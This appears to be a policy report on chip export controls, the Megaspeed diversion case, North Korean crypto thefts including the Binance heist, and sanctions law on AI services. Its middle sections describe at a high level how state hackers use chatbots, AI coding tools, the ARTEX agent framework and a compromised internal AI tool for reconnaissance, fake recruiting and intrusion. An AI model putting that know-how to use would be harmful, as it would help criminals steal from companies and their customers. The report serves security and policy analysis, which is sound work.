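| Another company headquartered in the US | No licence; monthly reports | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
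| Government agency | Licence, case by case | No licence |
| Local private company | Licence, case by case | Licence, with a presumption of approval, unless BIS has exempted the company |

### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. If each chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of the server cost, that would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

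Megaspeed may have rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, or it may have sent the chips to China. Sending them without a licence would have been plainly illegal, but the legal status of past rentals is disputed.

There is good evidence that the Chinese technology company Alibaba has rented computing capacity in the region. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity and took some of their assets as security, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The source added that such prepayments are common in the industry. Corporate records support part of this account. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary,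 Speedmatrix, pledged computing equipment to Apex in June 2024. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

The evidence that chips went to China is weaker. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no AI chips. A senior Indonesian official, speaking anonymously in The Straits Times's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. The police declined to say how many chips might have taken this route. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that shipping records seen by Reuters show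 the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. The missing chips could be in China or in another data centre in the region.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges when they published this chronology in November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

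Singapore's police began their own investigation in February 2025. They found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Press allegations that she spied for China remain unverified, and even if true, they would not show where the chips went.

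On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, and it will normally refuse licences to supply them. BIS can list a company without proving a crime, and IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* notes that a listing is not a conviction. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Seventeen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and senators from both parties complained publicly about the delay. If the shipping records are right, Nvidia hardware was still reaching the Indonesian subsidiary in 2026, months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The suppliers included a server maker owned by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Nvidia's own ban was evidently a poor substitute for an Entity List entry, which would have applied to every supplier of American-controlled chips.

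### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. These are still allegations, and they cover only the schemes investigators found. The Institute for Progress's 7 per cent estimate for smuggling is a forecast for the end of 2027.

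Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explains that companies record the sales in Singapore but send most of the chips straight to other countries, as Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance* reports. Many multinational companies bill this way. The gap between the two figures includes a great many legal sales as well as any smuggled chips, so it doesn't measure how much smuggling takes place.

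Import records are better, because they show that a chip arrived somewhere, though not that it stayed. Malaysia hopes to fill this gap by comparing imports with electricity use. This could identify a data centre that needs inspecting, such as one that has imported 10,000 chips and uses almost no power. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why the method cannot produce a count. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power. Processors, networking and cooling also use power, in amounts that vary from site to site, and chips may sit in a warehouse for months before being installed. Finding out whether 500 chips were missing from a large data centre would require checking serial numbers on site.

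### What Malaysia and Singapore can see

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington without driving away an industry that has brought in nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. In July 2025, it began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country, including those bound for China, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The permits cover chips leaving Malaysia, but smugglers are unlikely to apply for them, and the government kept no matching record of imports. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of Nvidia chip buyers.

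The government plans to collect the information itself through a proposed law that would require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, where they are and who operates them. Johari said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that the requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls. Ministers expect to put the bill to Parliament in 2027. By then, the US deadline for existing rental arrangements may have passed.

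Even honest operators may know how much power a tenant uses but have little idea who uses its chips. Many run colocation sites, where they supply the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Speedmatrix was such a tenant, according to the trade ministry. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. A disclosure law could override those agreements, but it would not give operators information they lack.

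Malaysia's treatment of Speedmatrix shows how few legal tools it had. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company, because he could not see which law it would have broken by buying chips for its own use. Less than two weeks later, government agencies were checking the company and the police were investigating. Johari has also given different accounts of whether tenants smuggled chips abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that he acknowledged that some had imported chips legally and then smuggled them out. Later in November, he told reporters in Shenzhen that he had yet to see documents showing that tenants had done so.

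Singapore is better placed to monitor chips within its own borders. Wong says the government tracks the chips used there and knows which data centres have them, and he has offered to help American officials check. But Megaspeed's chips never entered Singapore, so this tracking would not have found them. Singapore has asked the United States for information about the case and, according to Wong, has not received all of it. He also says that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them.

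BIS will soon know much more about chip buyers than the Malaysian or Singaporean government does. Licence applications will show what local companies want to buy, and the monthly reports will cover American companies. If BIS shared those records, Malaysian customs officers could check whether the chips were still where the buyer said they would be. BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews licences, but Malaysia and Singapore can do little with their own powers unless the United States shares the buyers' names.

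### Lawful buyers and the choice of countries

The licence requirement burdens legitimate local companies. A Thai hospital group that wants its own AI servers must wait for a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same servers in Bangkok without one and rent them to the hospital. This exemption probably reduces the risk of smuggling, since BIS can fine an American parent company far more easily than a shell company in Jakarta, but it also steers business to American cloud companies. Johari wants to see shipping documents before he blames any tenant, and told reporters, "We cannot simply accuse", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

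BIS argues that the licence requirement is not a ban, because the agency reviews each sale separately. That is a fair answer if BIS decides quickly. A licence requirement would also have been useful against a company like Megaspeed, because the exporter would have had to name the buyer and its intended use before shipping $2 billion of chips. A determined smuggler can lie on the application, but prosecutors can then bring charges over the false statement.

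The choice of countries is harder to defend. Megaspeed had companies in all four Southeast Asian countries on the list, which may help explain why BIS chose them but doesn't explain why it chose Brazil. BIS also presumes that it will approve licences for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists because of national security and missile concerns, but not for Singapore. Singapore took American agents to Megaspeed's premises in 2025. If cooperation with BIS were the main test, Singapore should have been treated better than the countries in Group D:4.

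The US's treatment of the UAE suggests that alliances and investment matter at least as much as the risk of diversion. The UAE promised to protect American technology, as Malaysia and Singapore have, but it also offered a military partnership and money for American data centres. BIS may be right that a government with so much at stake will guard its chips carefully. But if that is the reasoning, the list partly reflects how much a country can offer Washington, whereas a smuggler choosing a new route will care only about how well customs officers check the cargo.

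## North Korea: cyber theft as state revenue, and what AI adds to it

The chip rules described so far barely affect North Korea, whose hackers can steal cryptocurrency with laptops, stolen passwords and ordinary AI subscriptions. Sanctions over the country's nuclear weapons and missiles restrict most of its trade and keep its banks out of the international financial system. Cryptocurrency lets it avoid much of the effect of these sanctions, because the holder can send it abroad in minutes without a bank, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the network has confirmed it. Before the regime turned to hacking, it smuggled cigarettes and forged dollar bills to fund itself, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026).

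Stealing cryptocurrency costs North Korea very little. The state picks gifted students, trains them at institutions such as Moranbong College in Pyongyang, and can let them pursue one company for months. Because they work for the government, they don't risk arrest at home as members of a private gang would. North Korea has thousands of hackers, but experts told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for the activity behind the largest thefts, may involve only a dozen or so people.

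### How much North Korea takes

The fullest official count comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which the United States and ten other countries formed after a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024. In October 2025, the team estimated that North Korea had stolen $2.8 billion from cryptocurrency companies in more than 40 heists between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Recorded Future. The US State Department later added $400 million for the three months after the team's report came out.

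Companies that trace cryptocurrency on its public ledgers arrive at similar totals for North Korean thefts. Chainalysis counted $2.02 billion for 2025, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA* (2026). Elliptic's count had already passed $2 billion by early October of that year, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Their agreement is better evidence of the sums, which anyone can read from the ledgers, than of the culprits, since the firms may rely on the same clues when they decide which thefts were North Korean.

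Three-quarters of Chainalysis's figure for 2025 came from one theft in February, when TraderTraitor took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The hackers spent months targeting one system administrator at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and then waited for the right moment.

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in 20 minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The sum equals nearly 20 per cent of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs said North Korea had stolen about as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined.

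Binance had about $3 billion of the stolen funds frozen within a day, according to its *Security Incident Update*. It had help from Tether, Circle and other partners. Tether and Circle issue tokens tied to the dollar and can stop particular addresses from moving them. In its later incident report, Binance put the amount frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. That leaves the thieves with about $3.5 billion before the costs of laundering, more than twice the Bybit haul. Binance covered its customers' losses with its own money.

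North Korea also earns money from IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and hand most of their pay to the state. Some rely on "laptop farms" in the United States, where an accomplice keeps the employer's computers running so that the worker seems to be in the country. In March 2024, the UN's expert panel estimated that these workers brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. Wages aren't recorded on a public ledger, so this estimate is much rougher than the theft totals.

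### Who robbed Binance

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor on 31 October, two days after the theft. TRM Labs and Chainalysis had already named the same group. The FBI published 628 cryptocurrency addresses connected to the stolen money and asked exchanges to block them, but it did not name any individuals or establish how the thieves got into Binance's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

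North Korea denies involvement. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The Choson Sinbo, the newspaper of a pro-Pyongyang association of Koreans in Japan, argued that the FBI had not explained how it knew who controlled the wallets or what connected those people to North Korea, according to HeadTopics' *바이낸스 해킹 주범 북한, AI 해킹 기술 '정착' 단계 진입*.

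President Trump also expressed doubt, telling reporters on the evening of the FBI's announcement, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). The remark is hard to weigh because he gave no reason for it and has often spoken proudly of his diplomacy with Kim.

North Korea is by far the most likely culprit. The FBI and two private companies all reached that conclusion, and the method was familiar. Binance says it blocked 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspects were North Korean, many of which also used fake interviews and malware aimed at developers. The Choson Sinbo is right that outsiders cannot check the attribution from what the FBI has published, because a list of addresses shows where the money went but little about who sent it.

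### Theft and the regime's other income

Recorded Future exaggerates when it describes North Korea as the one state "whose entire foreign currency revenue stream is cyber-enabled theft". North Korea also sells goods to China and arms to Russia. The IT workers' wages come from fraud, but their employers pay them for work.

North Korea's arms sales to Russia alone may be worth as much as its thefts. In a 2024 study for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Olena Guseinova estimated that the two countries had made arms deals worth $1.7 billion to $5.5 billion since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The MSMT and State Department figures for theft in 2024 and 2025 add up to $3.2 billion, which is within her range. Recorded Future may still be right, because Russia probably pays for some of the weapons with oil, food and military technology instead of foreign currency.

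The Straits Times more defensibly calls hacking one of the regime's most important sources of revenue, and reports that TraderTraitor's thefts could be funding nearly half of the banned weapons programmes. It also claims that theft now far exceeds the income from China and Russia. That may be true of 2026, if the thieves launder what remains of the Binance money, but Guseinova's estimate makes it doubtful for earlier years. Recorded Future's argument about AI doesn't depend on the word "entire", because a government that earns even a third of its foreign money by hacking has a strong reason to want better tools for it.

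### AI at each stage of a theft

The evidence that North Korean hackers use AI comes from companies that each see only part of the hackers' activity. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can read what a user types into its service, but it usually cannot see what the user does with the answer. Microsoft sees emails, files, web domains and infected computers, and often has to infer AI's involvement from the speed or style of the work. None of these companies would see a model that the hackers run on their own machines.

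Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), the broadest source on the subject, ranks eight North Korean groups on a four-stage scale from "emerging" to "operationalized", where AI is part of the whole workflow. Three groups are at the top, including Jade Sleet (Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor), and none is still at the bottom, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, not how much more it steals as a result. Microsoft found that people still direct the operations.

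**Research.** The hackers begin by finding out which companies hold large sums and which employees control the money. In June 2026, an engineer on the Binance team that maintains its wallet systems installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026).

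AI is well suited to this kind of background work. In November 2025, Google reported that a North Korean group had asked its Gemini model about cryptocurrency and where wallet programs store their data. The group also tried to use Gemini to develop code for stealing cryptocurrency. Google could see the requests, which are better evidence of intent than anything Microsoft can infer from a finished file, but they don't show whether a theft followed.

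**Contact.** The attackers then approach someone with useful access, often with a job offer. In September, a man who called himself a project director contacted a Binance software engineer through a real recruitment site. The engineer went through two rounds of interviews, one with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist.

Microsoft observed TraderTraitor running a similar operation in June. Between the 8th and the 12th, the group posed as recruiters for a fake blockchain company with its own web domains and social media profiles, then did the same with two more fake companies. Microsoft concluded from the campaign's speed and breadth that the group was using generative AI. This inference is reasonable, though a well-staffed team with good templates might also create three fake companies in a week.

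The evidence against another group, Onyx Sleet, is stronger. Microsoft found more than 100 PDF files that the group had made in August and September to trick South Korean users, each with details about its target. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens of them within minutes, much faster than a person could write them. Microsoft also found signs that Emerald Sleet, its name for the espionage group Kimsuky, had created fake voices and video, but said it could not measure their effect, according to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* (2026).

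North Korean IT workers use false identities to apply for jobs. TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks Microsoft says* (2026) describes how they use AI to list names that suit a supposed nationality and to tailor CVs to each vacancy. They also use AI to answer interview questions, solve coding tests, translate into natural English and alter photographs and voices.

AI companies have seen the same scheme on their own services. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for CVs, interview answers and excuses for avoiding video calls. It tentatively linked them to North Korea because their behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had described. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, although some could not write basic code or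 communicate professionally in English without it.

Anthropic's finding matters for the economics of the scheme because these workers could not have held the jobs at all without AI. Companies can close the workers' accounts when they find them, and Microsoft has suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. But free email accounts are easy to replace, so the number is better evidence of the scheme's scale than of damage to it.

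**Breaking in.** The Binance engineer's interviewers asked him to download code onto his work computer as a test. The code contained malware that Binance's security tools did not detect.

Microsoft thinks AI coding tools such as Cursor have probably helped several North Korean groups, including TraderTraitor, write software of this kind. The security company Expel has more direct evidence about a group it calls HexagonalRodent, because the group left exposed the prompts it had written to generate its code. The group used ChatGPT and Cursor, and lured programmers with fake jobs and infected coding tests. In the first three months of 2026, its software collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 developers' computers. Those wallets held up to $12 million, but Expel could not confirm that the hackers had withdrawn it all, because some owners may have protected their wallets with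 physical keys. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, said that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but few are highly skilled, and that AI lets the weaker ones run campaigns that work.

The first computer that attackers infect rarely controls any money, so they look for passwords and permissions that will get them further into the network. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft reported in March 2026 that North Korean groups were using AI to study unfamiliar networks, find credentials and analyse the security tools that might detect them. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) notes that hackers were at that time only experimenting with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

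By November, two North Korean groups had begun using ARTEX, an AI agent program for testing a network's defences by attacking it. The operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. Its creator published it for free in July, so nobody needed an approved account to get it, although it still needs a language model to work. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports a case, described by Microsoft, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's protected store. The article does not identify who ran that attack, and Chinese groups also use ARTEX.

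At Binance, the attackers reached the internal service that authorises payments and used it to give their own program partial control over one of the exchange's wallets, without needing the wallet's private key. There is no public evidence that North Korean hackers have used AI for the final step of any theft, which is taking and laundering the money.

The hackers then have to turn the stolen tokens into money they can spend. The FBI saw TraderTraitor convert most of the Binance haul into ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. No company can freeze ether the way Tether and Circle can freeze their own tokens. The FBI expects further conversions through services that swap currencies without a bank or a conventional exchange. Elliptic found that the laundering was clearly automated, but could not tell whether a person or an AI had chosen the first destinations. Ordinary software can split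 and forward payments quickly, so automation alone is not evidence of AI.

### Did AI help to rob Binance?

The only documented use of AI in the Binance theft involved one of Binance's own internal tools. On 20 October, the attackers used this tool and the infected computer to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them they found a permission to launch programs on Binance's systems, which they used nine days later to start the theft. Binance has listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts of its report do not explain what the tool was or how it gave the attackers control of other computers.

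Press reports have gone further. The headline of Constantin's article states as fact that the hackers used AI, but in the text she attributes the idea to security experts in a Bloomberg report and adds that nobody has confirmed it. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor's novel techniques suggest it is using AI heavily. He may have seen evidence that he cannot publish, but the techniques could equally come from a small team of very good hackers working without AI, and the same article describes TraderTraitor as an elite unit.

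Microsoft's report cannot settle the matter because it was published on the day of the theft. But it makes the experts' view plausible, since the group had apparently used AI to pose as recruiters only months before a fake recruiter approached the Binance engineer. Even so, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that no step of the attack required a language model apart from the internal tool. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* lists his examples, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the overly broad permissions, all of which hackers were using before ChatGPT existed.

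If the attackers did use a commercial chatbot to write to the engineer, closing their account might have delayed them. It would not have blocked their access to Binance's own tool, which they reached from an employee's computer. In that respect, the theft is more like the insider and contractor cases than like a banned customer opening an account.

### The productivity argument

Recorded Future's claim about a 20 to 30 per cent productivity gain, made six months before the Binance theft, rests on how much skilled labour thefts require. A tool that lets a junior hacker do a senior one's work, or cuts weeks from the planning, should increase the number of thefts the same staff carry out.

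A simple equation shows what that would be worth:

revenue = number of attempts × success rate × average haul

Suppose North Korea's hackers make 100 serious attempts a year and steal $100 million in each of the 20 that succeed. That comes to $2 billion, about what the country stole in 2025. If AI lets the same people make 20 to 30 per cent more attempts and nothing else changes, they steal an extra $400 million to $600 million a year.

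If research and contact take up 40 per cent of the hackers' time, and AI halves that time, each attempt takes 80 per cent as long and the same staff can make 25 per cent more attempts. Any good chatbot might be capable of this, even one that is a year or two old.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changes. Small shifts in the success rate can double the gain or wipe it out:

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Average haul | Revenue |
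|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 20% | $100 million | $2.0 billion |
| More attempts | 125 | 20% | $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| More attempts, more convincing | 125 | 24% | $100 million | $3.0 billion |
| More attempts, easier to detect | 125 | 16% | $100 million | $2.0 billion |

There are reasons to expect either shift. Fluent English and a well-researched job offer should fool more people. But ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its rapid retries stand out in a company's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that AI attack tools in general "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be quieter. Exchanges can also use AI, and Binance says it has expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour.

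The average haul might also fall if most of the extra attempts come from weaker hackers. HexagonalRodent, the best-documented example of AI making such hackers productive, gained access to at most $12 million in three months. At that rate it would take at most $48 million in a year, about 2.4 per cent of $2 billion. Ten more groups like it would together bring in less than a third of what TraderTraitor took from Bybit.

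The average is a poor guide because a few enormous thefts account for most of the money. Without the Bybit theft, Chainalysis's total for 2025 falls to about $520 million. Elliptic had counted more than thirty other thefts by early October, so a typical one brought in no more than about $17 million. If AI led to 25 per cent more thefts of that size, North Korea would gain around $130 million, far less than the simple calculation suggests.

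More attempts also raise the chance of a huge theft. Suppose North Korea has a one-in-five chance each year of stealing $6.3 billion at once. If 20 to 30 per cent more attempts raised that chance in proportion, to between 24 and 26 per cent, the gain would average $250 million to $380 million a year before any of the money was frozen, though in most years it would be zero. Nobody knows the real odds, but the number of attempts does seem to matter. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, wrote that the attackers appeared to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems over many months, and had compromised only a few. Easier research and better messages would help such a campaign.

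Recorded Future is therefore probably right that modest AI is valuable to North Korea, but its figure of 20 to 30 per cent is a guess that the theft totals can neither confirm nor refute. Those totals rose from about $2 billion in 2025 to more than $6 billion in 2026, largely because of what was stolen in one evening. With swings of that size, a productivity gain of a quarter would be undetectable, and so would the effect of a policy that removed it.

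Exchanges can control the average haul more than AI companies can control the number of attempts. Binance lost $6.3 billion in 20 minutes partly because a permission on one engineer's computer opened a route to its payment system. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends stricter limits on what employees can download to work laptops and on their permissions. An exchange could also cap how much its systems will pay out in an hour without further approval, which would reduce the loss even if the attackers had the best AI model available.

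## North Korea, Iran and Russia under sanctions law

Sanctions law bars OpenAI from providing ChatGPT to North Korean hackers. The ban comes from United Nations and US sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, not from any rule about AI, and most of those sanctions predate modern chatbots. Iran is under a general US embargo with exceptions for ordinary people's use of the internet. Russia faces many narrower bans, which leave some AI services legal.

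### What the bans on North Korea cover

Someone in Pyongyang who wants AI might buy a graphics card, rent a server abroad, open a chatbot account or download an open-weight model. Whether any of these is illegal depends mainly on a UN resolution, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and a US executive order.

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2397 (2017)* in December 2017, after North Korea launched a ballistic missile. Paragraph 7 requires every member state to prevent the supply, sale or transfer to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Customs officers around the world use HS, or Harmonized System, codes to classify goods. Chapter 84 includes computers and their parts, and chapter 85 includes microchips, so a graphics card should fall under one of them.

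The word "industrial" leaves some doubt, because nobody would normally call a gaming card industrial machinery, and the United Nations also used the word in its summary of the resolution. But paragraph 7 refers to both chapters without exempting consumer goods, and paragraph 6, which deals with North Korea's own exports, describes chapter 85 simply as electrical equipment. The broader reading, which includes consumer goods, is also more practical, since a customs officer can check a code more easily than a buyer's purpose. China seems to apply the broader reading. *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026), published by Daily NK, a Seoul news organisation with sources inside North Korea, reports that Chinese customs will not clear sanctioned computers and parts, so traders smuggle them across the border.

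Paragraph 7 does not cover rented servers, because a server in Shanghai does not move when someone logs in to it remotely. It also does not cover chatbot accounts or downloaded files, because they have no customs code.

The EAR's rules are much stricter for North Korea than for China. Under BIS's *§ 746.4 North Korea*, an exporter needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR except ordinary food and medicine, and a BIS guidance page, *North Korea export controls*, confirms that this is still the policy. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only at the scale of hundreds of H100s, but an exporter needs a licence to send North Korea even one old gaming card. BIS might also treat the card as a luxury good, for which it generally refuses licences, because its list of luxury goods includes "electronic entertainment software and equipment". The few exceptions to the licence requirement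 cover items such as journalists' equipment, gifts and travellers' baggage.

The EAR is much weaker on services. BIS long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and the November rule changes this only above its threshold. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule covers, including North Korea, but North Korean hackers need far less computing power than the threshold. A chatbot user receives answers rather than the software that produces them, so BIS would find it hard to call the account an export. The EAR also generally excludes published software and technology, so an open-weight model is probably outside it.

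The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13722* (2016) fills most of these gaps. Section 3 prohibits the export to North Korea of "any goods, services, or technology" from the United States or by a US person anywhere. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats the ban in almost the same words. Services include rented servers and chatbot subscriptions, even free ones.

Many North Korean hackers and IT workers live in China or Russia. The order covers state hackers there too, even if a company could argue that an account used in Shenyang is not an export "to North Korea". Its other sections freeze the property of the North Korean government and the ruling Workers' Party, and forbid Americans to provide services to either or for their benefit. The order defines the government to include its agencies and the entities it controls, and so the hackers who work for them. The Treasury's *North Korea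 Sanctions Regulations* (Federal Register, 2018) also cover a front company if blocked persons own at least half of it, whether or not it is on a sanctions list.

American sanctions law exempts personal communications and "information or informational materials", such as books and films. These exemptions are unlikely to help a North Korean agency. OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions* explains that they do not apply to transactions prohibited under the UN Participation Act, and the sanctions order on North Korea rests partly on that act. OFAC does allow some services, including telephone calls and mail with North Korea. It also lets registered aid groups support schools there, but not in science, mathematics or computer programming. This exclusion suggests that American companies are also not allowed to sell the country's hackers a chatbot that writes code.

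Open-weight models are the hardest case. OFAC's ban also covers items outside the EAR. In 2024 OFAC gave aid groups permission to send North Korea certain items of this kind, which would have been unnecessary if the ban didn't cover them. An American who emailed model weights to an institute in Pyongyang would therefore probably break the law, even if anyone could download the same file. A developer that posts the weights publicly is in a better position, because it isn't sending them to North Korea in particular and could claim that they are informational materials, but the order's text doesn't settle the question.

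| | Graphics card | Rented server | Chatbot account | Open-weight download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2397, paragraph 7 | Banned, on the broader reading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EAR | Licence required | Licence required only above the remote-access threshold | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Executive Order 13722 | Banned unless BIS licenses the export | Banned for US providers | Banned for US providers | Probably banned if sent directly; unclear if posted publicly |

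Apart from the EAR, which also applies to American technology abroad, the US bans mainly bind Americans. Executive Order 13722 counts an American company's foreign branches as US persons, but not its subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The parent still may not approve or assist a deal that would be illegal for the parent itself. A Chinese cloud company has no such duty, but the Treasury can sanction anyone who gives blocked North Koreans "technological support", and any company that sells software to North Korea if the sale may benefit its government. A Chinese company with American customers or a dollar bank account has reason to take that risk seriously.

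### Iran

North Korea has very few private internet users, so a near-total ban takes away little that the government there lets ordinary people use. Iran has tens of millions, and many of them use foreign services to get around state censorship. The United States therefore allows a wide range of internet services to Iran despite its general embargo.

OFAC's embargo on Iran covers trade and investment, as BIS notes in the EAR. An exporter may not send AI servers to a company in Tehran, and an American cloud company may not rent that company computing power for general use. The main exception for internet services is General License D-2, which OFAC issued in September 2022, when the Iranian government was cutting off internet access during protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody.

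The licence authorised American companies to provide Iranians with services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", free or paid. Its examples included email, social media, video calls, online games, e-learning platforms, web maps and automated translation. It also covered cloud services that supported these, as well as phones, laptops and some other consumer equipment. It did not generally allow companies to serve the Iranian government.

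OFAC wrote the licence two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI chatbots are not among its examples. They could still be covered, because the list begins with "such as", so it isn't complete, and it includes translation and e-learning. A student in Isfahan who asks a chatbot to translate a chemistry lesson is doing something very close to what OFAC allowed. But the licence is for services connected with communication, which normally means communication between people, so a chatbot that drafts a message to a friend fits better than one that writes code for a business.

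A company can't easily sort these uses in advance, because one account can serve for all of them. A translation feature inside a messaging app looks safe, while selling a general-purpose model to Iranian businesses looks risky. A cautious company would ask OFAC for guidance or a specific licence, or refuse Iranian customers. Refusing them is the cheapest option, but it cuts off students as well as state hackers.

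Open-weight models raise the same question for Iran as for North Korea, but an American developer has a stronger defence if ordinary Iranians download a published model, because the exemptions are partly meant to allow sharing information with them.

### Russia

The United States has no general embargo on Russia, so a company has to check what it is selling and to whom. BIS imposed the main chip controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It required licences for a broad range of chips, computers and telecommunications equipment, including many made abroad with American technology, and said it would generally refuse applications. In May 2023 it extended the licence requirement to every type of good in three chapters of the US tariff schedule, including chapters 84 and 85, which Resolution 2397 also uses for North Korea. An old graphics card therefore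 generally needs a licence for Russia too, apart from a narrow exception for some consumer devices.

The rules on services are looser. In June 2024, the Treasury banned Americans from providing IT consulting and design services to anyone in Russia, starting that September. It also banned IT support and cloud services, but only for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. An American cloud company may not host a Moscow factory's design program, and an AI assistant built into that program would presumably be banned too. The ban does not clearly cover a bare server on which a Russian start-up runs an open-weight model, or a student's chatbot subscription. The Treasury has also licensed many services connected with internet communication, much as it has for Iranians.

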